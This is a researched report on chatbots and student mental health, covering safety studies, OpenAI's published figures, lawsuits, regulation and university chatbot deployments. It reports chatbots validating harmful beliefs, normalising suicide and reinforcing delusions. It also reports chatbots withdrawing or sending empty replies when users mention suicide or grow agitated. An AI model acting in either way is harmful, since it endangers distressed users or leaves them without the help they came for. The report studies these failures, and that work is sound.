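These studies are a good guide to what to look for, but not a reliable description of current chatbots. The researchers tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet and Haiku, and Llama 3.1 and 3.2. They set out to identify kinds of failure, not to measure how common each was. They also told the chatbots to act as counsellors, so some of the risks, such as rigid use of a therapy technique, would matter less in a chatbot that only offered comfort.

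Better models will not solve the lack of accountability when a chatbot makes a mistake. In Brown University's *New study* (2025), Iftikhar accepts that human therapists can make the same mistakes, but points out that governing boards can hold therapists to account, while no established rules do so for chatbots.

### Tests of 2026 models

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared companion and general-purpose chatbots under the same conditions between May and July 2026. A language model played six people in a suicidal crisis, from teenagers to an elderly widow, in 960 conversations of 20 turns. The person had suicidal thoughts in half of the conversations and a suicide plan in the other half. Another model, GPT-5.4, counted the chatbots' harmful behaviours, such as validating a harmful belief, taking the place of professional care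 or making suicide seem normal.

| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more harmful behaviours |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" character | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" character | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" character | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The AI companions often listened without judging but seldom referred anyone to crisis help. Grok 4.3 recognised the risk in 85% of conversations but still produced many harmful replies. GPT-5.5 did better when the person had a suicide plan (10.0%) than when they only had suicidal thoughts (23.3%), which fits the concern that less explicit risk is harder to handle.

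The gap between the best and worst products is too large to dismiss, but the exact percentages are uncertain. Six experts reviewed the definitions of harmful behaviour, but only GPT-5.4 applied them to the conversations. A character that plays a therapist will almost inevitably score badly for replacing professional care, the definition the experts disputed most. The simulated people also lived in Singapore, and some models may have misinterpreted their mix of languages.

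The result for GPT-5.5 is the most relevant to the many students who use ChatGPT. It is fairly encouraging, but GPT-5.5 still produced at least one harmful behaviour in 48.3% of conversations, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 46.7%.

A chatbot also needs to do more than avoid harmful replies. For *DistressBench* (2026), Rein, Oathout and colleagues had licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors write the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide, self-harm and severe distress. The clinicians also specified what a good reply to each should contain. The best of 25 current models, Muse Spark 1.2, met 88.4% of these requirements, weighted by importance, and the middle-ranked model met 71.4%. Models nearly always avoided moralising and dangerous suggestions, but they were much worse at giving people practical steps to calm down, where the median score was 46.0%.

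In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it left out some help that the clinicians had asked for. Rein and colleagues read 200 of these conversations and found that 94.5% still offered some route to a person, though often a generic one. Multiplying 35.3% by the remaining 5.5% suggests that only about 2% of fully recognised crises passed without any mention of human help. A student would usually get a crisis line number, but perhaps not the right one, because the clinicians' requirements assume services in the United States.

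Longer replies also have an advantage in the scoring because they have more chances to meet a requirement. Muse Spark 1.2 typically wrote 747 words per reply, more than twice as many as the typical model. A student who can hardly concentrate may not read a reply that long to the end.

### When the chatbot withdraws

Having a chatbot end the conversation whenever suicide comes up could prevent most harmful replies, but *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) warns that withdrawal can feel like dismissal or abandonment and may discourage people from seeking help elsewhere. The older chatbots in *Therapy as an NLP Task* sometimes did something similar, abruptly ending sessions when a client mentioned depression or self-harm, while human peer counsellors stayed. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) describes a study of six chatbots from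 2025 in which few consistently kept the conversation open.

A version of the problem persisted in 2026, when Claude Fable 5 returned an empty final reply in 7.5% of Rein and colleagues' attempts. The rate was 34.2% in conversations where the user was growing more agitated, but only 0.8% in those about planning suicide. The empty replies seem to come from an automatic filter that reacted more to angry language than to danger. The overall rate fell to 1.7% with Fable 5.1. The researchers reached both models through a developer connection, so people using the ordinary app may never have encountered the filter. But for a student who has just written something very hard to say, an empty reply could be worse than a clumsy one.

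### What OpenAI has published about its users

In October 2025 OpenAI released estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious trouble in a given week. Platformer reports that 0.15% expressed suicidal intent, 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, and 0.07% showed signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is 1.2 million people.

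If 10,000 students at a university use ChatGPT every week, the same rate would mean that about 15 of them express suicidal intent to it in a week. Tutors and counsellors would not hear about most of these conversations. The real number could be higher or lower, because students are not typical users and OpenAI has not published figures for them. It is also unclear from weekly figures whether the same people return or new ones replace them.

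OpenAI changed its models at the same time, with advice from 170 mental health experts, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). In its own tests on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the share of acceptable replies rose from 77% to 91%. OpenAI had already introduced parental controls, which do little for adult students. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), it announced a feature that would let adults name a trusted contact, which could be more useful to a student living away from home.

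Outside tests since then have found uneven progress. In the audit *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), one observer described GPT-5 as redirecting a user and reinforcing the user's delusion in a single sentence, though the model did better than GPT-4o overall. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) put 30 questions about suicide to several models. On questions in the second-highest risk category, GPT-5 answered directly 33.6% of the time, GPT-5.1 78.8% and GPT-5.2 56.2%. A direct answer isn't necessarily harmful, and the paper comes from the makers of Ash, a rival wellbeing chatbot, but the figures give reason not to assume that each new version is safer than the last. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 later did comparatively well in the tests by Moore, Aquilina and Liao and their colleagues.

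### The lawsuits

Several families have sued OpenAI over the deaths of young people. In November 2025 the parents of a 23-year-old who had recently finished a master's degree at Texas A&M University filed a complaint in California, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thinking for hours on the night he died. Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* reports that a Canadian mother has also sued in California over her daughter's death. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, which appears to cover the same case, reports that the mother blames the chatbot's design.

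Some of the other cases concern school pupils or people who survived. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three suits in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes another case, in which a Californian with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide.

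In its November 2025 response to a lawsuit over the death of a 16-year-old boy, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It argued that the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help and that he had broken its terms of use by getting around its safeguards. The lawsuit's account and OpenAI's are compatible in one respect, since a chatbot can recommend a crisis line many times and still give harmful replies in between.

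By 1 December 2026, the suit over the 15-year-old was one of 33 coordinated cases against OpenAI, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Eight US states filed their own suits on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) compares these to earlier claims against Meta. The families' allegations and OpenAI's denials are not court findings, and many of the conversations took place with models that newer ones have since replaced.

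### People who say a chatbot helped, and why neither kind of case gives a rate

Other people credit a chatbot with keeping them alive. In 2024 Bethanie Maples and three Stanford colleagues published a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika. Thirty of them volunteered that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. In the Cibyl study, nine people described using AI to get through an acute crisis.

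These accounts deserve the same respect and caution as the families'. Replika did badly in the tests by Liao and colleagues, but that does not mean the thirty students were wrong. A companion can comfort one person and endanger another, and the product has changed since the survey. But the students cannot know what would have happened without Replika. Most suicidal crises pass, and some of the students might have rung a friend instead.

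Comparing the 33 lawsuits with the 30 grateful students does not show that chatbots help as often as they harm, because both groups selected themselves. Families can sue only if they know about the conversations, and people who died cannot answer a survey about whether Replika helped them. Nobody has counted all the students who talked to a chatbot in a crisis, so there is no way to calculate how often chatbots help or harm them.

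Even a full count of suicides among a chatbot's users would not show how many it had caused. About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in late 2025 were typical of the world's population, about 72,000 of them would die by suicide in a year even if it had no effect on anyone. Some would have talked to it beforehand, just as some would have talked to a friend or searched the internet. Individual cases would not show whether ChatGPT had raised or lowered the total, even by several thousand deaths.

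Developers are best placed to find out more. When OpenAI introduces a safeguard, it could release it to a random half of users first, then compare how many in each half contacted a crisis service or a trusted person. Deaths would be too rare and hard to trace for most such studies, but researchers could ask consenting users a week later whether they were safe and whether they had told anyone.

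## Where automated support should stop

Even the better chatbots make harmful mistakes with people in crisis, but they can explain how to book a counselling appointment with little risk. Supporters of the third view therefore want universities to decide task by task what a chatbot may do. Michael Cowling of RMIT University and Joseph Crawford, who led the 2024 survey of students using ChatGPT, set out a version of this view in Times Higher Education in April 2026. They would let a chatbot answer routine questions, tell students which services exist, help them book appointments and help them practise what to say to an adviser. They would not let it provide counselling or therapy, diagnose students, or do crisis triage or safety planning. Crisis triage means deciding how urgently someone who may be in danger needs help. A safety plan is a short list that a person at risk of suicide usually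 writes with a professional, covering warning signs, ways of coping, people to ring and how to keep dangerous items out of reach.

Cowling and Crawford compare a chatbot to a smooth salesperson, who sounds reassuring because that keeps the customer talking. Their claim that language models do not reason or assess risk is too strong, since even Grok 4.3, which did badly in the safety tests, recognised the risk in most conversations. They argue more convincingly that a university that makes a chatbot part of its support is responsible for what happens to the students who use it. They therefore want the chatbot to state its limits in every conversation and always show a way to reach a person, and staff to audit its replies. They would judge it by whether students at risk reach a person sooner, not by how much staff time it saves.

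They are less definite about comfort. They accept that a chatbot can relieve passing loneliness when little is at stake, as a friendly barista might, but they don't want it to present itself as a student's main source of emotional support. Even if it doesn't, it may become the main source for a student who talks to it every night.

### The case for letting supervised chatbots do more

A strict rule against therapy could exclude Kai, the wellbeing chatbot with the best evidence, because it taught CBT techniques. Kai also had clinicians on call, and supporters of such products can argue that safety depends less on what a chatbot does than on what happens when something goes wrong. If so, a CBT exercise from a chatbot with a psychologist on call may be safer than sympathy from an unsupervised one, even though the exercise sounds more clinical.

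Reason Foundation's *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear*, commentary from an American think tank, objects that a ban could deny people a new form of safe and effective treatment. Utah legislators chose to regulate mental health chatbots instead of banning them. Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check* reports that an earlier state agreement covering a student-focused mental health chatbot helped shape the law. Utah had made the agreement under its regulatory sandbox, a scheme for trying out products under adjusted rules.

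The case for supervised chatbots is fairly strong for students with mild or moderate distress, like those in the Kai trial. It is much weaker for students in crisis, whom the trial excluded. Clinicians on call can miss these students because they read only what the software flags. A student who hints at suicide in words the software misses has no more human supervision than she would with ChatGPT. A university would also have to pay clinicians to be available at night, when much of the use happens, although saving staff time is a large part of a chatbot's appeal to managers.

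### Information, comfort and coping exercises

Telling a student how to register for a resit takes little judgement, only correct and current facts. If the chatbot gives her last year's deadline, she may still lose her place on the course. But staff can check such answers in advance, and the university is responsible for a chatbot that it provides. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that it was not responsible for what its chatbot had told a bereaved passenger about discounted fares, and ordered the airline to pay compensation. That ruling does not bind courts elsewhere, but a university would find it hard to make the same argument. If the student gets the wrong date from ChatGPT instead, she probably has nobody to complain to.

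Rehearsing a conversation with a chatbot is nearly as safe. A student can practise telling her tutor that she has stopped sleeping, and the most likely harm is that her rehearsed account makes the problem sound tidier than it is.

Comforting a distressed student takes more judgement than it seems to. A chatbot has to acknowledge her shame without agreeing that everyone would be better off without her, and recognise when kind words are not enough. Its mistakes are hard to detect because she may feel better and tell nobody. A flatmate can also comfort her clumsily and isn't formally accountable for it, but will see her the next morning. Still, a university can't sensibly forbid its chatbot to comfort anyone. A student who writes that she can't stop crying and receives only a link to the wellbeing service may take it as a rejection. A few kind sentences and an offer to help her contact someone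 would be better.

The main judgement in offering a coping exercise is whether it suits the person. Planning one small task for tomorrow won't harm most students. But someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder could turn an exercise for checking her thoughts into another way of seeking reassurance, and someone with an eating disorder might ask for help sticking to a "healthy routine". In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association in the United States took its chatbot, Tessa, offline after users reported that it had given them weight-loss advice. The developer and the organisation offering the exercises should be accountable for such errors, which is possible only if they follow up with users. Kai's results support offering exercises to students with mild or moderate distress, so the case for allowing these exercises is stronger than the case for banning anything that resembles therapy.

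### Screening, and why a PHQ-9 score of 10 is not a diagnosis

Screening means asking many people the same questions to find those who need a closer look. A chatbot can ask a student the nine questions of the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire and add up her answers without exercising judgement, but deciding what the total means requires it.

Suppose a student fills in the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, just before her exams. Over the past fortnight she has had trouble sleeping nearly every day (3 points), felt tired nearly every day (3), and on more than half the days had a poor appetite (2) and trouble concentrating (2). She scores 10, the usual threshold for further assessment. But she has reported neither low mood nor loss of interest, and the standard criteria for major depression require at least one of them. A clinician would also ask whether her symptoms interfere with her life and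 whether they have another explanation, such as a thyroid problem, a medicine or a bereavement. The clinician would also ask whether she has ever had a manic episode, which would point to bipolar disorder and a different treatment.

Even an accurate depression questionnaire flags many people who are not depressed. In validation studies, a score of 10 or more on the PHQ-9 has picked out roughly 88% of people with major depression, but also 15% of those without it. If 100 of 1,000 students had major depression, that cutoff would flag 88 of them and 135 of the other students. A chatbot that told all 223 they were depressed would be wrong about six in ten of them.

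A low total can also be misleading. A student who reports thoughts of death or self-harm nearly every day but no other symptoms scores only 3, and somebody should talk to her the same day.

Automatic scoring is therefore acceptable if a named person reads the results and contacts students, including those who give a worrying answer to the last question. California legislators drew a similar line in a 2026 bill, SB 903. According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), the bill would have let AI score a mental health questionnaire but required a licensed professional to interpret the result. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting partly that professionals would have had to approve routine screening decisions directly. He had a point, since a person who must sign off every score of 2 may soon stop reading them. A university could have staff review every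 high total and every positive answer to the last question, and spot-check the rest.

### Triage, counselling and diagnosis

Triage means comparing students and deciding whom to see first. Suppose two students write that they can't cope, and one has no family nearby and missed her last two appointments. An adviser with access to the records might see her first. A mistake can leave a student in danger waiting behind one who only needs an extension, so the person running the queue should be responsible for the order. A chatbot could still collect details beforehand. It would also be fairly safe to let it move students up the queue but never down, because its errors would then waste staff time more often than they delayed urgent help.

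A chatbot can't counsel anyone, because counselling by definition involves an accountable practitioner, but that definition doesn't settle whether its conversations could do the same good. The better reason for caution is that counselling tends to go wrong slowly. A student may spend two months learning to manage her anxiety about seminars when the real trouble is a violent boyfriend she has not mentioned. A counsellor may notice what she avoids, discuss the case with a supervisor and change course, and the student can complain if the work was careless. Developers could give a chatbot some of these safeguards, for example by having a clinician review each student's progress every fortnight. If a chatbot had them and did well in trials against individual counselling, it would be reasonable to let it do more than the third view allows, but no developer has published such a result with students.

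A clinician making a diagnosis has to gather evidence as well as interpret it. Current models may reason about a written case as well as many doctors do, but a student's own account leaves out details she does not know are relevant. A misdiagnosis can lead to the wrong treatment. For example, an antidepressant taken on its own can trigger mania in someone with bipolar disorder. If a student relies on a chatbot's diagnosis, she bears the consequences of a mistake herself, without a clinician who is accountable to her and to a regulator. She can still use a chatbot to prepare for an appointment by writing down when her symptoms began and what makes them worse.

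### When one alert in twelve is real

Cowling and Crawford want conservative triggers, meaning that a chatbot should refer a student to a person even when it is unclear whether the student is at risk. This can create a lot of work for staff. In a hypothetical example, students have 10,000 conversations with a university's chatbot, and 50 of them involve a real risk of suicide or serious harm. A detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would flag about 540 conversations, of which 45 involve a real risk.

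Suppose a detector screens 10,000 students, 50 of whom are at real risk. It finds 45 of the 50 and misses 5. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,950, or about 498 students. Staff receive about 543 alerts, of which roughly one in twelve is real. The detector is quite accurate, but real risk is so rare that a small error rate among the other students produces most of the alerts.

If staff spend 15 minutes on each alert, they need about 136 hours, most of one person's working month. One person could not do it alone, because many alerts will come at night. Staff must also take each new alert seriously, even after a run of false alarms from students joking about their dissertations.

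Changing the detector's threshold changes the balance between the two kinds of error.

| Setting | Real cases found | Missed | False alarms | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (catches 60%, wrongly flags 0.5%) | 30 | 20 | 50 | 3 in 8 |
| Middle (catches 90%, wrongly flags 5%) | 45 | 5 | 498 | 1 in 12 |
| Cautious (catches 98%, wrongly flags 15%) | 49 | 1 | 1,493 | 1 in 31 |

Whether a cautious threshold is right depends on how much worse it is to miss a real case than to raise a false alarm. Let *p* be the probability that a conversation involves real risk, *M* the harm of missing it and *F* the harm of a false alarm. Flagging the conversation is worthwhile if

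*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*.

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, staff should hear about any conversation with more than about a 1% chance of real risk. The middle setting finds 15 more real cases than the strict one and raises 448 more false alarms, or about 30 for each extra case, which is clearly worth it. The cautious setting finds another 4 cases and raises another 995 false alarms, or about 249 for each. That is too many if a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, but not if it is 1,000 times as bad, as many people would say of a student's death.

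Cowling and Crawford call false alarms an inconvenience, which is fair if the response is mild. A student loses only a few seconds if the chatbot mistakenly asks her whether she is thinking about suicide and gives her a number to ring. But if campus security knocks on her door at midnight because she wrote that her essay was killing her, she may never confide in anyone at the university again. A university could therefore set a low threshold for asking about suicide and a higher one for contacting a student without her agreement.

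Overwork can also cancel out the benefit of a cautious threshold. If 1,542 alerts tired staff so much that they dismissed one real case in ten, they would act on about 44 real cases, fewer than the 45 that careful staff would act on at the middle setting. A university that wants a cautious detector has to hire enough people to review its alerts.

### Whether warnings change what students would do

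Telling students plainly that a chatbot is not a counsellor would be much cheaper. In *Privacy assurances and professional-boundary warnings in generative AI mental health chatbots*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a warning makes a difference. They asked 768 college students in China to imagine that their university had introduced a chatbot for questions about stress, sleep and study pressure, and randomly assigned 192 students to read each of four descriptions of it.

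One version included a warning that the chatbot was no substitute for diagnosis, psychotherapy or crisis care, and that students in severe distress should contact a professional. Another included a promise to collect little personal information and to protect it. A third included both, and the fourth included neither. The students then rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

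The warning made students more willing to seek professional help if they needed it. Their average willingness score rose from 3.34 with neither message to 3.77 with the warning alone and 3.96 with both the warning and the privacy assurance. Overreliance, which included delaying professional help because the chatbot seemed useful, fell from 3.10 with neither message to 2.66 with the warning alone and 2.42 with both. The warning changed each score by about 0.7 standard deviations, averaged over the groups with and without the privacy assurance, which is a large effect for two or three sentences. The privacy assurance on its own hardly changed either score.

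Zhang and colleagues measured "calibrated trust", which combines confidence in the chatbot as a limited tool with awareness of what it cannot do. It rose from 3.34 to 3.49 with the warning alone, to 3.55 with the assurance alone and to 3.98 with both. Because the measure includes awareness of limits, a higher score does not necessarily mean that students trusted the chatbot more. Their willingness to use it for minor support rose slightly with the warning alone, from 3.28 to 3.48, and reached 4.00 with both messages. This is some evidence that universities can be honest about a chatbot's limits without driving students away.

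These effects would probably be smaller in practice. Students read that people in severe distress should contact a professional, and minutes later the researchers asked whether they would contact one. Some may just have repeated the advice. The students did not use a chatbot, and the scenario did not put them in distress. A student who is in distress may not remember a warning she clicked past in September. Zhang and colleagues recommend repeating the warning when a user mentions severe distress or self-harm, and testing it in working chatbots by counting how many people follow a link to help. A university could also show the warning to a random half of its chatbot's users and compare how many in each half book an appointment.

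On its own, the privacy assurance raised students' ratings of how well the chatbot protected their privacy from 3.34 to 3.92, and their willingness to use it for minor support from 3.28 to 3.66. It could therefore do harm if it were untrue, for instance if the company kept transcripts for longer than students expected. An honest assurance would also have to mention that staff may read flagged conversations.

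### American state laws

The American laws mostly restrict how a company describes or designs its product. The best known is the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025. Under the Act, nobody may offer therapy to the public in Illinois, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed professionals may use AI for scheduling, notes and finding services to refer clients to, but may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions, detect emotions or communicate therapeutically with clients. The fine is up to $10,000 per violation.

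The Act's definition of therapeutic communication covers much of what universities call emotional support. In a clinical or professional setting, it includes offering "emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" to someone in distress. If a counselling centre in Chicago used a chatbot to comfort students on its waiting list, its licensed counsellors would probably be breaking the law. Religious counselling is exempt if it is explicitly faith-based, so a university chaplain might have more freedom to use AI. Peer support is also exempt, as are public self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy.

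The Act's exemption for self-help could discourage the clinical supervision that makes a product like Kai safer. A wellbeing app with no clinicians can describe itself as self-help and may fall outside the Act. If the same app hires licensed psychologists to oversee its conversations, it looks more like a professional service in which AI communicates with clients, which the Act forbids. A court might read the Act differently.

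Nevada's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) bars companies from claiming that their AI can provide professional mental health care and from offering AI "specifically programmed" to do so. A companion service that itself offered a character called "Therapist" would more clearly fall under this ban than ChatGPT. The law also bars public schools from using AI to do a school counsellor's mental health work, but this restriction does not apply to universities.

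Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) permits mental health chatbots under certain conditions. The chatbot must disclose that it is not human before a person starts using it, when they return after seven days away, and whenever anyone asks. Suppliers may not sell what users type or use it to target most advertising. The law covers a chatbot if its conversations resemble those with a therapist and its supplier claims, or a reasonable person would believe, that it can provide therapy or help someone manage a mental health condition. It excludes tools that only connect people to a human therapist, so it would also exclude a chatbot limited to signposting.

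Sources disagree on how many states have such laws. In October, *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a survey published by an app maker, listed six, including Utah. In November, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) left out Utah, which has no ban, but added Colorado and Maine. Cowling and Crawford mention a similar law in Kentucky, which is on neither list. The number may well grow, since legislators introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026).

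California would have been the largest state to follow Illinois, but Governor Newsom vetoed SB 903 on 30 September, after it passed its final votes by 40 to 0 and 74 to 1 (LegiScan, *CA SB903*, 2026). The bill's limits, as described in Becker's Behavioral Health's *California AI therapy bot ban heads to governor's desk*, were much like those in Illinois. Newsom did sign a law that stops AI in health facilities from independently doing work reserved for licensed staff. He also signed one on companion chatbots, but it protects minors, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), so most university students are too old to benefit.

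### Medical device law in the UK and the EU

The UK and the EU rely mainly on their medical device rules, which can cover software. Whether an app counts as a device depends largely on its intended purpose, which regulators judge from the maker's instructions and marketing. A company that sells a chatbot to treat depression or assess its severity probably has to show that it is safe and performs as claimed, but it could probably sell nearly the same chatbot to help students "unwind" without meeting the device rules. The EU's 2017 regulation excludes software for general purposes and for lifestyle and wellbeing. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually needs an independent body's approval before it can be sold in the EU.

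This approach has the advantage of regulating claims that companies actually make, but it also gives them a reason to make vaguer ones. A general-purpose chatbot falls outside medical device rules as long as its maker claims no medical purpose, even if many people use it for one. Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency took this position on language models in 2023. The EU's separate AI Act covers general-purpose chatbots, but on this point it mainly requires companies to make sure people know they are talking to an AI.

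| Law | What it restricts or requires | Does it cover a student using ChatGPT for comfort? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, with similar laws in Rhode Island and Vermont | No therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it | Probably not, unless the maker offers it as therapy |
| Nevada | No claims to give professional care, and no AI specifically programmed to give it | Only if the maker makes such claims |
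| Tennessee | No advertising AI as a qualified mental health professional | Only if the maker advertises it that way |
| Utah | Disclosure, and limits on selling data and advertising | Possibly, if a reasonable person would think it can help manage a condition |
| Companion-chatbot laws in eleven states | A notice that the user is talking to an AI, and referral to crisis services | Depends on how each state defines a companion |
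| UK and EU device rules | Evidence of safety and performance for software with a medical purpose | No, if the maker claims no medical purpose |

### Professional bodies

Professional bodies generally want people to keep control of therapy. In November 2025 the American Psychological Association advised the public not to rely on chatbots or wellness apps in place of a qualified professional. California's associations of psychologists and of marriage and family therapists are among the sponsors of SB 903, according to a California Legislature analysis. The office of Senator Padilla, who introduced the bill, described its principle as allowing AI to be a professional's tool but not the professional. In *AI regulation in Nevada*, written for social workers, NASW Nevada welcomes that state's law on similar grounds. Jennifer Hollenberger, who teaches social work, argues in Christian Scholar's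 Review that AI can help with administration but direct care should stay with people.

These bodies know what can go wrong in therapy, but their members would also lose work if chatbots replaced them, much as the companies behind wellbeing chatbots gain from favourable trials. Hollenberger's main example is a chatbot that listed New York's tall bridges for someone who had just lost a job. It comes from research published in 2025, and newer models often respond better to such hints, but her argument about care does not depend on it.

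A profession's rules bind only its members. A professional body can discipline a counsellor who lets a chatbot answer clients unsupervised, but it has no power over OpenAI. Students who see a professional or use a supervised product therefore have the most protection. But most students who seek comfort from a chatbot use ChatGPT, which few of these rules were written to cover.

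## What universities are doing, and what falls to their staff

Universities have almost no control over how ChatGPT answers their students. They can teach students to use it more safely, offer a chatbot of their own, or make it easier to reach a person. Universities are trying all three, but some of the best-known projects are still being planned, and few results have been published.

### Guidance for students

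Nic Streatfield, director of student support at the University of Bath, says students are already using AI for wellbeing support, so the university has written guidance on its benefits and risks. The university's *Thinking about using GenAI for wellbeing support* suggests that students ask a chatbot to list their concerns before they meet their academic adviser, help them find words for how they have been feeling, organise a crowded week or suggest ways to calm down. Its sample request for calming techniques ends by asking the chatbot to remind the student to seek professional support if things feel unmanageable.

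Bath also advises students to leave out their full names, student numbers and other people's names, and to use a chatbot to help them reflect on a decision but not to make it. It says students who feel more anxious, ashamed or dependent afterwards should talk to a person instead. They should never rely on a chatbot in a crisis, let it decide whether they need urgent help, or use it when they are thinking about harming themselves. The university says it does not monitor private use, so it can't intervene if a chatbot gives a student unsafe information.

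The rule about self-harm is the hardest to follow, because a student thinking of harming herself may already be messaging a chatbot. She may take the rule to mean that she should close the chat, but the important thing is that she rings someone. Bath lists several 24-hour numbers at the top of its page, but they help only students who have seen it.

The University of Surrey's *AI and Mental Health* covers much the same ground and adds a privacy test, which is whether the student would be comfortable if what she typed leaked or someone connected it to her. Surrey also directs students to an app for messaging or video-calling a human counsellor at any hour. This gives a student awake at two in the morning an alternative to ChatGPT that warnings alone would not provide.

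The University of Edinburgh's *AI mental health*, from June 2026, includes questions for judging a chatbot, such as whether clinicians have tested it and how long the company keeps data. But it also encourages students to put as much information as they can into a request, which conflicts with its own warning about privacy. It states that generative AI can't effectively detect suicide risk, although the better current models usually recognise it in tests. A student who has had a sensible answer from one of these models may discount its accurate warnings as well.

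There is little evidence on whether such pages change what students do. The Chinese experiment on warnings measured only what students said they would do. Reaching students may be a bigger problem. Wonkhe reports that 17% of people in the Cibyl study were not aware of any support from their university.

### Chatbots that universities have bought

Several American universities have bought Wayhaven, the wellbeing chatbot whose one-week study had no control group. In Schafler's *University Launches Wayhaven AI Coach to Complement Other Wellness Systems, Human Support*, a manager at the University of Houston describes it as a safer tool for students who are already using AI. Wake Forest University offers it mainly as a guide to campus services and events. The university's *AI Wellness Concierge* page states that it does not provide therapy, diagnosis or clinical treatment, a limit close to the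 one Cowling and Crawford propose.

Staff at Furman University, a small institution in South Carolina, introduced first-years to Wayhaven, an AI support app, at summer orientation and again during a course in autumn 2025. Holt, Davidson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 74 of these students for *Use of a Tailored AI Support App and Students' Feelings of Connection*. About 8% used the app a few times a month or more, and 75% rarely or never did. Only 18% of the ratings of its usefulness were favourable, and 56% were neutral. Meanwhile, about 53% of the students used general-purpose chatbots frequently or occasionally.

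The survey was voluntary, and students who ignored the app may well have ignored the survey too, so real use could be even lower. The survey also can't show whether Wayhaven helps the students who use it, because most of the 87% who said it had nothing to do with their sense of belonging had hardly opened it. The figures suggest that providing a safer chatbot won't by itself draw students away from the one they already use for coursework.

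The University of the Western Cape in South Africa has had more success with Wysa, a wellbeing chatbot that uses techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy. Khan, Kayser and Madiba (2025), in *Enhancing student well-being and success through AI-driven mental-health support*, report 4,871 users between September 2023 and April 2025, or about 19% of those who could have used it. They averaged 7.1 sessions of about 26 minutes, or roughly three hours per user. Of the 325 users who answered a survey, 91% found it beneficial for managing stress and emotional wellbeing. But only about one user in fifteen answered, and there was no control group, so these ratings do not establish that Wysa improved anyone's mental health.

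The university also expanded its student support centre to five full-time and three part-time counsellors and hired a traditional healer who is also a social worker, according to EDUCAUSE Review's *How the University of the Western Cape Layers a Chatbot*. Staff say students now often try the chatbot before coming for therapy. One student said the chatbot had taught them the words to use. The waiting list for therapy has grown, which the centre's director calls "a happy problem" because more students recognise that they need help.

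If she is right, the chatbot is leading students to human help, as its supporters say it does. But demand might have grown without it, since the university was expanding its services and talking more openly about mental health. Either way, a manager who buys a chatbot to shorten the counselling queue could end up with a longer one, and should also budget for more counsellors.

### Evergreen at Dartmouth

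Dartmouth College in New Hampshire is building its own chatbot, Evie, as part of an app called Evergreen. *Announcing Evergreen, an AI Tool for Student Well-Being* (2025), written by the app's developers, describes it as meant to help students before their struggles become clinical problems. In the first version, Evie follows dialogues that students have written and experts have reviewed, on subjects such as sleep, nutrition and exercise, rather than generating its own replies. Students also choose what to say from a fixed set of options, according to *World’s first campus wellness AI under development at Dartmouth* (2025), an article in the student newspaper, The Dartmouth. Scripted replies protect students from a bad improvised answer, but a student who thinks everyone would be better off without her can't tell Evie so unless somebody has written that option.

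If the student who failed her exam gives permission, Evergreen can also use her location, heart rate, sleep, step count, deadlines and meals, and she can decide separately about each kind of data. It could therefore detect that she sleeps four hours a night, which she would not mention to ChatGPT. A student whose sleep has become irregular might get a nudge towards the module on sleep, though this is still much less than a tutor noticing and asking about it.

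The developers are vaguer about when a person would hear of a problem. Dartmouth says a clinical team will oversee the first version during its trial. The Dartmouth's *DSG Senators consider solutions to student mental health ‘crisis’* (2026) reports that Michael Heinz, a psychiatrist on the project, told student senators there are "off-ramps" for students whose problems are too severe for the app. In LearningWell's *Digital Wellbeing at Dartmouth*, he explains that the generative version would signpost such students to services at the college. Neither account specifies when a clinician would receive an alert or contact a student, which students would need to know before confiding in the app.

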